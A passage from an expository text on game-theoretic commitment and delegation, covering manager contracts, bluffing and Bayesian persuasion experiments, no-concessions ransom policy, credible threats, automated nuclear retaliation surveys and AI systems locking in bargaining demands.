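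Gerratana and Koçkesen also describe earlier work on contracts that hold despite renegotiation. In Dewatripont's 1988 model, an established firm signs a contract with its union before a competitor decides whether to enter the market. By the time the union could propose new terms, the firm has learned something the union doesn't know. This makes agreement harder, so the original contract may keep the competitor out. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) studied principals and agents who can't simply pay each other compensation, and so may find no new contract that suits them both.

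The chance to renegotiate a contract destroys it as a commitment if the opponent has already acted on it, but owners can gain from renegotiation that happens in the open and before the game starts. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* analyses two firms that choose quantities and can revise their managers' contracts before these become common knowledge. The owners can then agree on any market outcome that gives each of them at least the profit from the equilibrium without renegotiation (11.52 in the example above). These outcomes include the one with the highest joint profit.

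### How people behave

Huck and colleagues tested the sales bonus with 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin, half playing owners and half playing managers. Each owner and manager stayed paired for 15 "years". At the start of each year, the two owners in a market each chose between a contract based on profit alone and one with a sales bonus. All four participants saw both owners' choices, and the managers then chose quantities. The market was five times the size of the example above, with 60 in place of 12, so the theory predicts that both owners will pay the bonus and each manager will make 24 units, compared with 20 without bonuses.

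There were three groups of 24. The first faced the same rival firm throughout, and its managers chose quantities four times a year. The other two met a new rival every year, with managers choosing four times a year in the second group and once a year in the third. The last two columns show average output in markets where only one owner paid the bonus.

| Group | Share of owners' choices that included the bonus | Output of the manager with the bonus (theory: 28) | Output of the manager without it (theory: 16) |
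|---|---|---|---|
| Same rival, four choices a year | 17.8% | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| New rival each year, four choices | 16.1% | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| New rival each year, one choice | 26.7% | 26.3 | 20.6 |

Owners mostly avoided the bonus, and in the second group none of them used it in the last five years. Some of this was probably cooperation between owners who saw that bonuses would hurt them both. But cooperation in experiments of this kind usually declines with time, and here it grew or held steady. Huck and colleagues found a better explanation in the managers' choices. A manager without a bonus was supposed to produce less when his rival was aggressive. The best reply to an output of 24 is about 18, but managers in the first two groups produced between 21 and 23.

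As a result, the bonus didn't raise the owners' earnings. In the first group, if only one owner used it, she should have earned about 448 points, compared with 400 if neither did. She actually earned 293, and the other owner earned 272. Given how the managers behaved, an owner in any of the three groups earned more without the bonus, whatever the other owner did, and the owners seem to have learned this.

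The managers who refused to give way reduced their own pay as well as the rival's. Huck and colleagues suggest that people dislike earning less than someone in the same position and will give up some money to prevent it. They add that the theory might predict behavior better when firms have different costs, because people then already expect unequal results. The experiment also had limits. The owners could choose only one size of bonus, and a smaller one might have provoked less resistance. Both owners paid the bonus in just 13 of the 270 market years. Professional managers whose jobs depend on profit might also give way more readily than students do. Still, the opponents in this experiment could see the contract perfectly and had ample opportunity to learn what it meant, and the commitment failed because they would not give the best reply.

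Results from ultimatum-game experiments also depart from the theory. The proposer moves first and needs no commitment, so hiring a delegate to make the offer should gain him nothing. But Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that his share rose when he used a delegate, whether delegation was required or optional. A likely reason, mentioned by Huck and colleagues, is that a responder who rejects a mean offer would also hurt the delegate. The delegate's value here comes from the responder's sympathy rather than from skill or a binding contract.

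A responder who used a delegate under hidden terms did worse, because proposers expected the delegate to accept a tough offer more readily than the responder would, and so offered less. In Koçkesen and Ok's argument, the proposer instead treats a hired agent as a sign of toughness. That inference takes several steps, and in their example the proposer must be at least 80 percent sure of it. Proposers in the experiment evidently found it more natural to think that someone bargaining over another person's money would settle. A principal who hires an agent to look tough should therefore show the opponent the contract if she can.

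Agents may also reduce what the two sides have to share. People who bargain face to face in laboratories nearly always reach efficient deals, while real negotiations often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) argue in *Bargaining through agents* that the difference arises because real negotiators are usually agents. In their experiment, inefficiency rose substantially when agents bargained in place of principals. Two agents whose contracts bind them to incompatible prices can leave a house unsold, as the crossed letters did in Schelling's example.

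## Bluffing: an announced rate or the agent's judgement

To bluff is to make a bet, claim or threat without the strength or intention to back it up. A contract helps a principal by making her agent's behaviour predictable, but a bluffer needs her opponent to stay unsure. She could still announce how often she bluffs and bind herself to that rate, without revealing which of her bets are bluffs. Announcing the rate doesn't help her at cards, but it can help her a great deal in court.

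### A card game with one bet

The principal and the opponent are playing for a pot of 1. She draws a hand that is strong or weak with equal probability, and only she sees it. She can decline to bet (check) or bet 1. If she checks, she wins the pot with a strong hand and loses it with a weak one. If she bets and the opponent folds, she wins the pot whatever her hand. If he calls, he puts in 1 as well, and she wins the pot and his 1, for a total of 2, with a strong hand or loses the 1 she bet with a weak one.

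She should always bet a strong hand. Suppose she also bets a share s of her weak hands. She then averages 1 − s/2 if her opponent always calls and 0.5 + s/2 if he always folds. If he knows s, he chooses whichever response is worse for her.

| Share of weak hands she bets | He always calls | He always folds | Her average against his best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
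| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| All | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The best rate to announce is one half. At that rate, one bet in three is a bluff, and the opponent breaks even by calling because a call risks 1 to win 2.

She also averages 0.75 if she announces nothing and both play well. In the equilibrium, he calls half of her bets. A bluff then wins 1 as often as it loses 1, so it earns the same as checking a weak hand, and she has no reason to bluff more or less than half the time. The two players' winnings always add up to the pot, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and by the minimax theorem she can't gain by announcing.

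Announcing the wrong bluffing rate lowers her average. If she binds herself to bluff with every weak hand, he calls every time and she averages 0.5. If she makes the same mistake without announcing it and he calls half the time, she still averages 0.75 and loses nothing by the mistake until he notices.

Now suppose she lets a better player take her seat. Many opponents don't call exactly half the time. Against one who calls only 30 percent of bets, an agent that bluffs with every weak hand averages 0.85. Against one who calls 70 percent, an agent that never bluffs also averages 0.85. An agent that mistakes one kind of opponent for the other averages 0.65. If the two kinds are equally common, the agent beats 0.75 as long as it judges them correctly more than half the time, and at 80 percent accuracy it averages 0.81. When it can't tell which kind it faces, it can go back to bluffing with half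 its weak hands, which averages 0.75 against anyone.

An agent that can tell from the opponent's face, before betting, whether he will call does better still, because it can bluff only when he will fold. It then averages 1 however often he calls. If he calls more often, its strong hands earn more and its bluffs earn less by the same amount. Ordering the agent to bluff at a fixed rate would waste this skill.

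### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. If the judge learns nothing more, he acquits everyone.

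The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what she has chosen, and the law requires her to report the full outcome. If she chooses an investigation that always reveals the truth, she wins convictions in 30 percent of cases. But she can instead choose one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for some innocent ones.

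Let x be the share of innocent defendants whom the investigation reports as guilty. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and reported as such, and 70x are innocent but reported as guilty. The judge convicts if at least half of those reported as guilty really are, so 70x can be no more than 30. The largest possible x is 3/7, or about 43 percent. At that rate, 60 of the 100 defendants are reported as guilty, and the judge convicts all of them.

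No investigation can win more convictions from this judge. On average, at least half of the people he convicts must be guilty, and only 30 in 100 defendants are, so he convicts at most 60 in 100. The prosecutor can avoid the tie at exactly 3/7 by choosing 42 percent instead, and still win convictions in 59.4 percent of cases.

She never lies about a result, but she has committed to a rate of misleading evidence, much as the card player could commit to a rate of bluffing. All the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent produce the same report, just as all the strong hands and half of the weak ones produce the same bet. The judge knows that half of these reports are misleading and convicts anyway, because he can't tell which half.

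The rule works because the prosecutor loses nothing when the judge hears "innocent", since he would have acquitted without an investigation anyway. If he were already inclined to convict, she would do best not to investigate. Her gain also depends on how sure he must be to convict. If he must be at least 90 percent sure, he convicts at most a third of defendants, hardly more than if he knew the truth.

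Suppose the prosecutor hands the case to a skilled advocate who knows whether the defendant is guilty and can say anything without proof. If the judge convicted whenever the advocate said "guilty", the advocate would say it every time. The judge would then learn nothing from the word, so he would still think the chance of guilt was 30 percent and would acquit everyone, however much the advocate knew.

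| | Best committed rate | Opponent learns the truth | Agent free to choose, opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card player's average winnings | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Prosecutor's convictions | 60% | 30% | None |

### Why a bet can inform without a promise

The card player doesn't need a commitment because the bet itself partly separates strong hands from weak ones. If the opponent calls, she wins 1 more with a strong hand than she would after a fold, and loses 2 with a weak one. If she bluffed too often, the opponent would call more and the bluffs would lose money. The advocate's claim has no such check, since an acquittal hurts him equally whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

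A penalty for false claims could partly replace a commitment. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) describes a model by Nguyen and Tan in which the cost of sending a message depends on the truth, which makes the sender more credible. An advocate who would lose his licence for knowingly accusing an innocent person might be believable without an announced rule.

The two examples also differ in who would gain from the truth. If the card player showed her hand, her opponent would average 0.25 more than in equilibrium, and she would lose the same amount. If the judge learned the truth, he would decide every case correctly instead of 70 percent of them, and the prosecutor would get 30 convictions in 100 cases instead of none. The judge and prosecutor disagree only about the innocent. A commitment lets the prosecutor convey what they both want him to know about the guilty,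 and she then uses the resulting trust to convict some of the innocent as well.

She keeps the whole gain. Under her best rule, the judge correctly convicts 30 defendants in 100 and correctly acquits 40, so he is right 70 percent of the time, the same as if he had acquitted everyone without listening.

### When the commitment may fail

Prosecutors can pressure a laboratory, as governments can a statistics office. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a sender whose announced rule produces the report only with some probability, called her credibility. Otherwise she sees the truth and picks the message herself. The receiver can't tell whether the message came from the rule or from the sender's choice.

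A prosecutor with 80 percent credibility follows her official rule in 80 percent of cases and calls everyone guilty in the rest. That alone misreports 20 percent of the innocent, so her rule has to misreport them less often than it would with full credibility to keep the total share misreported at 3/7.

| Credibility | Innocent defendants the official rule reports as guilty | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
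| 100% | 43% | 60% |
| 80% | 29% | 60% |
| 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Below 57% | No rule is honest enough | None |

As her credibility falls, her convictions stay the same until it reaches 4/7, about 57 percent. Below that, even a completely honest official rule can't offset her interference, and the judge ignores every report. In the two-firm market, by contrast, the principal's profit fell gradually as she became more likely to abandon her quantity. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that if commitment has any value to a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, then for some starting beliefs a small loss of credibility causes a sudden drop in the sender's payoff. They also find that such a drop rarely occurs at full credibility, so a slightly unreliable commitment is usually worth nearly as much as a perfect one.

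In their example, the leader of a country wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good economy, a large investment earns the firm 1 and a small one earns 3/4. In a bad economy, a large investment loses 1 and a small one loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is good, no investment if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is bad, and the small investment otherwise. The leader gets 2 from a large investment and 1 from a small one. If the firm learns nothing about the economy, it makes the small investment and the leader gets 1.

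She can do better by having the central bank publish a report. If the bank is fully independent, the best report is right three times in four, and the firm invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad news, or 1.5 on average. If the bank resists her pressure only two times in three, she has to order a report that always reveals the truth, so that the firm still believes good news despite her meddling. Investment then averages 1.33. If the bank is any weaker, she can't persuade the firm of anything, and investment falls to 1.

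The firm does better when the bank sometimes gives in to the leader. It earns 1/4 on average if the bank is fully independent, the same as without a report, but 1/3 if the bank resists her interference only two times in three. The leader then has to release bad news that she would otherwise have blurred, and the firm gains more from that news than it loses from her interference.

These figures assume that the sender can steer the receiver to the equilibrium she likes best. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) cautions that this assumption is less convincing when her power to commit is limited. With 80 percent credibility and the rule in the table, there is also an equilibrium in which the judge always acquits. Nothing the prosecutor says in the cases she controls will then matter, so she may as well call the innocent guilty and the guilty innocent. If the judge expects that, he is right to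 doubt every "guilty" report. She can rule out this equilibrium by committing to call slightly under 18 percent of the innocent guilty, instead of 29 percent. A "guilty" report is then more likely true than false whatever she does in the cases she controls, and she gets convictions in about 54 percent of all cases.

The judge may also be unable to inspect how the prosecutor investigates and see only how many reports of each kind she issues. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) examines when those totals are enough for persuasion to work. A sender held only to her totals could secretly swap messages between cases. The prosecutor gains nothing by this, since a conviction is worth the same to her whoever the defendant is. But such persuasion fails in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and are more eager to sell the bad ones. A used-car dealer who may certify half of his cars would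 give the certificates to the worst ones and keep the best for himself.

### Whether people use a commitment to mislead

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an experiment with 384 students at New York University. A ball was drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, and a sender described it to a receiver. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Each sender first announced a rule for what to report about each colour, then saw the ball and could secretly change her report. The computer used the announced rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent; otherwise it used her final report. Pairs changed after each of the 25 rounds.

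With full commitment, the sender's best rule is to report every red ball and half of the blue ones as red, which makes a careful receiver guess red two thirds of the time. In half of the sessions, senders could report anything. In the rest, they could only tell the truth or send a blank message. The table shows how closely the ball's colour in the last ten rounds would match the guesses of a receiver who drew correct conclusions from the senders' actual behaviour, from 0 (the messages carried no information) to 1 (they revealed everything).

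| Chance that the announced rule applies | Any message allowed: theory | Any message allowed: observed | Truth or blank: theory | Truth or blank: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When senders could report anything, commitment made their reports more informative, as the theory predicts. Senders whose announced rule applied 80 percent of the time chose fairly informative rules, which scored 0.43, but the reports they switched to after seeing the ball scored only 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this, since they paid little attention to the announced rule when it applied 20 percent of the time and much more when it always applied.

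Commitment has the opposite effect when a sender can't lie. Without commitment, anyone with a red ball shows it, so the receiver can infer from a blank message that the ball is blue. A sender who can commit may promise to stay silent about all the red balls and half of the blue ones, which makes silence persuasive. If the prosecutor's advocate had to prove his claims, he would be like the sender who can't commit. He would win 30 convictions in 100, which is better than none but only half as many as he would win with a committed rule.

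Many senders failed to take advantage of commitment. In the sessions with free reporting and an 80 percent chance that the rule applied, Fréchette and colleagues found that 46 percent of strategies came close to what the theory predicts. But in 30 percent, the sender announced that she would call every ball red and then did so. A receiver who understands that rule learns nothing from the reports. The researchers call these senders commitment-blind because they behave as if nothing bound them. The experiment can't show whether these senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged the receivers.

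The receivers weren't perfect reasoners either. They became more willing to guess red as the evidence for red grew, but most didn't switch exactly when the probability of red reached one half. Against these receivers, a fully committed sender would have done best to call only about 37 percent of the blue balls red. A principal who announces a rate of misleading evidence should therefore stay well below the theoretical limit.

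She should also bluff less often if her audience is hard to convince. In another treatment, Fréchette and colleagues changed the payments so that a receiver should guess red only when at least 75 percent sure. Under the best rule, the sender then misreports only one blue ball in six, and the results again moved in the predicted direction.

### Choosing between a rule and an advocate

When a principal can commit but her agent can't, in a game like cards she should hand the decision to anyone who plays better than she does and announce nothing. If she wants to persuade someone who has reason to doubt her word, but who would act partly in her favour if they knew the truth, she should commit to a rule for reporting it. The agent's skill matters much less in this second case, because a careful listener discounts whatever the agent says.

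The comparison changes if some judges believe any advocate who says "guilty" while the rest ignore him. An uncommitted advocate then wins a conviction from every gullible judge, while the committed rule produces convictions 60 percent of the time with both kinds, so the uncommitted advocate does better only if more than 60 percent of judges are gullible. There might be that many, since Fréchette and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which receivers trusted unverifiable messages too much. But judges who hear the same advocate repeatedly should learn to discount him, while the committed rule keeps working even after they understand it.

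Commitment also adds nothing when the two sides never disagree. If the prosecutor wanted to convict only the guilty, the judge could believe her without her committing to a rule, and she would do best to let an advocate with the same aim and better information act for her.

The principal's ignorance is a more serious problem for the rule. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty and faces a judge who does. Suppose she assumes 30 percent and reports 3/7 of the innocent as guilty. If the true figure is 25 percent, fewer than half of her "guilty" reports are correct, so the judge convicts no one. If it is 40 percent, she wins 66 convictions per 100 defendants when she could have won 80. Overestimating the share of guilty defendants is much worse than underestimating it, so she may prefer a more honest rule. If she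 reported only a third of the innocent as guilty, the judge would still convict at 25 percent, but at 30 percent she would win about 7 fewer convictions per 100 defendants than under the first rule.

An experienced agent can help the prosecutor even if nobody believes what it says. It may know from previous cases how many defendants are guilty and how sure the judge needs to be, and can choose the tests accordingly. The judge doesn't have to trust its choice as long as he can see which tests it ordered and neither the agent nor the prosecutor can alter the results.

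## Threats: a fixed policy or case-by-case judgement

A skilled agent can help a principal who receives threats by identifying which ones are bluffs. But an agent known to give in whenever a threat is real gives people a reason to make real threats. A principal who publicly binds herself to refuse every demand removes that reason, but she suffers the harm from any threats people still carry out.

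Suppose that the target loses 10 if she pays a demand and 50 if a threatener carries out his threat. Of every 100 people who might threaten her, 60 would act if she refused and 40 would be bluffing. An agent who can tell them apart pays the 60 and ignores the 40, so she loses 60 × 10 = 600. If she is bound to refuse, the bluffers do her no harm, and many of the 60 won't bother to threaten someone who can't pay. But if 12 of the 60 threaten her anyway and then act, she also loses 12 × 50 = 600.

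In general, let s be the share of threats that are real, and let q be the share of threateners who would threaten a target bound to refuse and then carry out the threat. She loses 10s if she uses the agent and 50q if she is bound to refuse. Refusal is therefore better when q is below s/5, which means it must deter more than four in five of the people whose threats are real.

### What the formula assumes

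An agent will sometimes misjudge a threat. If it misreads one in ten real threats and one in ten bluffs, it pays 54 real threateners and 4 bluffers, and it refuses 6 people who then carry out their threats. The average cost is 8.8 per threatener. An agent that misreads more than one threat in seven would do better to pay everyone, which costs 10 per threatener.

The formula also treats the threats as fixed, although threateners respond to how the agent behaves. Bluffers who see that the agent pays only when threats are real have a reason to acquire the means to carry theirs out. And someone who knows that the agent will pay to avoid a loss of 50 can demand more than 10. An agent that negotiates well may be able to keep the demand down, which makes delegating to it more attractive.

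| Change to the example | Agent's average cost | Refusal is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.12 |
| Agent misreads one threat in ten | 8.8 | 0.18 |
| Every bluffer makes his threat real | 10 | 0.20 |
| Demands rise to 40 | 24 | 0.48 |
| Agent bargains demands down to 5 | 3 | 0.06 |

Refusal can deter only people who know about the policy and believe it. Even if all of those people gave up, the target would need at least 80 percent of the real threateners to be among them, because the rest would threaten her, find that she won't pay, and act. She also has to keep refusing after a real threat has arrived, when paying 10 would save her 50, and every threatener knows she has that incentive to pay.

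The averages also don't show who bears the loss. A government that refuses to ransom a hostage may protect other people, but the hostage is the one harmed by the refusal.

### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

The American policy of making no concessions dates from 1973, when members of the group Black September held several diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Asked about their demands, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the broadcast and, hours later, murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer came too late to deter the kidnapping, but according to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), what he said about this one case then became general policy.

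Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives three reasons why kidnappers might ignore such a policy: they may not know of it, believe it, or care about it. He uses a University of Maryland database that lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who probably knew nothing of the policy, carried out 18 of them. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118, and most were probably criminals who wanted cash and would take it from anyone. Together these make up 38 percent of the total. This share isn't directly comparable with the 20 percent limit in the example, because the data leave out kidnappers whom the policy deterred.

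Kidnappers have also had reason to doubt that governments will refuse to make concessions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. Some hostages came home, but kidnappers there seized others. Insight Threat Intelligence reports on a review of 20 countries that found wide differences between what governments said in public about ransoms and what happened in private.

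Many kidnappers may not care whether a government refuses concessions, because they want publicity or concessions from some other government. Others expect a family or an employer to pay, which American policy has never tried to prevent. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A government can bind itself more easily than it can bind families. Nigeria tried and failed to criminalise ransom payments in 2022, and the Institute for Security Studies describes Nigerians raising ransoms on social media since then.

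*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the strongest statistical case for refusing. They used a model that detects shifts in the average rate of kidnapping, and applied it to three groups of countries that differ in how often they concede. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and to 26 to 57 percent more in 1978–2013. If paying attracted 64 to 87 percent more real threats in the example above, the agent's cost would rise from 6 to between 9.8 and 11.2, and refusal would be better for any q below about 0.20 to 0.22.

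The groups differ less than their reputations suggest, though. Jenkins reports from the same study that from 2001 to 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 percent of cases involving Americans and 23.8 percent of cases involving citizens of ten countries thought to pay.

Other researchers looked for the deterrent effect and didn't find it. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates. The United States had the most (225), followed by Italy (148), France (143) and Britain (137). The United States and Britain refuse concessions, so one would expect them to rank lower if refusal worked well. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center likewise concluded in 2015 that jihadist groups often seize whoever is available, and that nationality mainly affects what happens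 to the hostages afterwards.

Simple counts can mislead, however, because they don't show how many people from each country the kidnappers could reach. There may be more Americans in dangerous places. In the Sahel, the number of foreigners fell sharply over a decade and jihadists turned to kidnapping local people, according to The Africanists' *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry*. A country whose citizens stopped travelling there would see fewer kidnappings whatever its policy. Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time, but the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria changed the risks over the same years. The numbers are also small, with about eight Americans kidnapped a year on average in Jenkins's data.

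What happens to the hostages is much less disputed. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), 33 percent of the British and 25 percent of the Americans. Jenkins thinks that jihadists' hostility to the United States explains part of the gap. But Loertscher and Milton noted that jihadists are similarly hostile to France, and French hostages were far more likely to come home.

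A government therefore has to weigh fewer kidnappings against worse outcomes for the hostages. In New America's data, 43 percent of American hostages died, remained captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19 percent of all Western hostages. If the policy caused the whole difference, refusal would have to prevent more than 56 percent of kidnappings to reduce the number of people lost. Brandt and colleagues' estimates for 2001–2013 imply that it prevents 39 to 47 percent. If the policy raised the rate only from 19 to 30 percent, and hostility accounted for the rest, refusal would slightly reduce the number of people lost. This crude calculation leaves out anyone the groups kill with the ransom money.

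Jenkins found that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups mattered more than policy on concessions. Brazil released 15 prisoners for one ambassador, then 40 for another and 70 for a third, while Uruguay refused to negotiate. Kidnappings continued in both countries until the governments brutally crushed the groups responsible. Having fewer people making threats would reduce the target's losses under either policy, so this finding doesn't favour refusing over making concessions.

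### Why a threat from a sensible agent fails

Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener as well. Suppose the threatener, who is now the principal, would lose 5 by carrying it out and gain nothing once the target has refused. If he leaves the decision to an agent who does whatever is best at the time, the agent will drop the threat as soon as the target refuses. The target knows this, and the agent's intelligence makes her more certain of it, so she refuses.

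If the threatener can visibly bind himself to act, the target has to choose between losing 10 and losing 50. She pays, and he gets 10 without incurring the cost of 5. But she may already be bound to refuse, in which case he loses 5. If a share r of targets are bound and he can't tell which, he averages 10(1 − r) − 5r, or 10 − 15r, so he gains on average as long as fewer than two thirds of them are bound. A few bound targets therefore don't protect the rest. Being bound helps a target only if threateners can see it before they choose whom to threaten.

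James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat believable, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by arranging to be penalized if he backs down, for example by making the threat in public so that voters will punish him. In the example, where acting loses him 5, any penalty above 5 makes backing down worse than acting. A leader sinks costs by spending money beforehand, for example on mobilizing troops. If he has spent 8, that money is gone whatever he does next, so he would still rather back down and lose 8 in total than act and lose 13.

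A threatener's sunk costs can persuade the target only by showing what kind of threatener he is. Suppose that someone who would really act values the concession at 20, while a bluffer values it at 10. Only the first would spend 11 to get it, so a target who sees the spending can infer that he means it. But he loses the 11 even if she gives in at once, whereas he would not then incur a penalty for backing down. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands with such a penalty than by sinking costs, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

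In Fearon's model, leaders never take on such costs and then back down when challenged. He acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Some threats would be so destructive to carry out that hardly any penalty for backing down would make them believable. A government would struggle to convince a nuclear-armed opponent that it would choose its own destruction over embarrassment. Schelling argued that it could threaten to create a risk instead. He described two mountain climbers tied together. If one wants something from the other, his threat to jump is hard to believe because jumping would kill them both. But if he moves towards the edge, where he might slip, his partner has a reason to give in before an accident happens.

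Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster and the target would lose 10 by conceding. She concedes if the risk of disaster is above 1 percent, since she would then lose more than 10 on average by holding out. If the threatener creates a risk of 2 percent, he only has to convince her that he will let the risk run, not that he would ever choose disaster. But he faces the same risk. If the concession is worth 10 to him, the gamble is worthwhile only if he is at least two thirds sure that she will concede in time.

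If she would lose 30 by conceding, she would hold out against any risk below 3 percent. The side with more at stake therefore has the advantage in such a contest, even if the other side has the better strategist. The danger also has to be partly outside the threatener's control. If he could always end the danger safely, she could wait for him to do it.

Delegating to an agent can create this risk. A government that gives junior officers authority to launch nuclear weapons raises the chance that one of them will launch without orders. This helps the threat because the government can't fully rely on those officers to wait for orders.

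### Whether automated retaliation is more believable

A government could also hand the decision to a machine that would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and couldn't reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker, so a person would still make the final choice.

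In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether full automation would make a nuclear threat more credible. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone first read a version in which Vladimir Putin's warning doesn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read one in which he explicitly threatens to use them, and either keeps the decision himself or leaves it to an AI system that launches automatically. They also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the orders.

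In the first study, with 800 members of the public, 35 percent thought a Russian nuclear strike was likely if NATO crossed the line after the vague warning, and 56 percent thought so after an explicit threat. The explicit threat reduced support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 percent. People also put the chance of a strike 12.3 percentage points higher when the machine decided than when Putin did, and 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line when the machine decided, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin did.

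A second study of about 1,060 people left out a sentence that said a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz then put the second version to 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read all three warnings.

| Average answers of members of Parliament | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, machine decides |
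|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a strike by accident | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians found the automated threat only slightly more credible than the one Putin controlled, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. In either case, automation deterred them without making a strike seem more likely, so the result only partly supports the steering-wheel argument.

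The design also removes the main practical difficulty, because participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real opponent would have to find that out. If it suspected a hidden override, it would find the machine's threat no more convincing than a threat from the person who could switch the machine off. And survey answers may not predict what leaders do in a crisis.

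The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. In the first study, explicit nuclear threats made people more willing to raise military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. The public, unlike the politicians, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, by over 13 percentage points in the first study. One reason to fear accidents is the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. A machine programmed to retaliate on such a warning would have launched regardless of his judgement. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are not a reason to build such a machine.

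### When commitments collide

If a target bound to refuse meets a threatener bound to carry out the threat, the target loses 50 and the threatener loses 5, although both would have preferred almost any settlement. Better methods of commitment don't by themselves prevent this. Leskelä points out that credible commitments could help AI systems keep peace agreements, but would also make threats more practical.

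The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same.

Suppose each system is equally likely to act at any time in a ten-day period, and verification takes a day. If one system verifies the other's demand before making its own, it settles for the remaining 40 percent. Otherwise they fight and both get nothing. The chance that they act within a day of each other is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, so each gets 40.5 percent of the resource on average, compared with 50 percent if they split it evenly. If verification took an hour, they would fight less than 1 percent of the time. But each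 system gains by acting first, so both have a reason to hurry. If both act on the first day, neither can verify the other's demand in time, and a fight is certain.

An obvious remedy is to make the commitment revocable, so that each system could demand 60 percent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. Suppose that a system with a revocable demand accepts 40 percent when the other can't back down, and that two systems with revocable demands split evenly. The table gives the first system's share, then the second's.

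| | Second system's demand is fixed | Second system's demand is revocable |
|---|---|---|
| First system's demand is fixed | 0 / 0 | 60 / 40 |
| First system's demand is revocable | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 |

This is the game of Chicken again, in which each system would like to be the only one that can't back down. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, a system may reason that it should keep its demand unconditional, because others will demand more if they see that it will back down.

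A more careful rule is to back down only for an opponent who would do the same, and otherwise hold firm. An opponent with a fixed demand would then get nothing, which removes the reason to make one. But each side would have to verify how the other's commitment would have made it respond to demands it never faced. The rule also does not deter an opponent that fixed its demand before learning of the rule. Holding firm against that opponent forfeits the 40 percent that giving way would have secured.

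### Committing early or waiting to learn more

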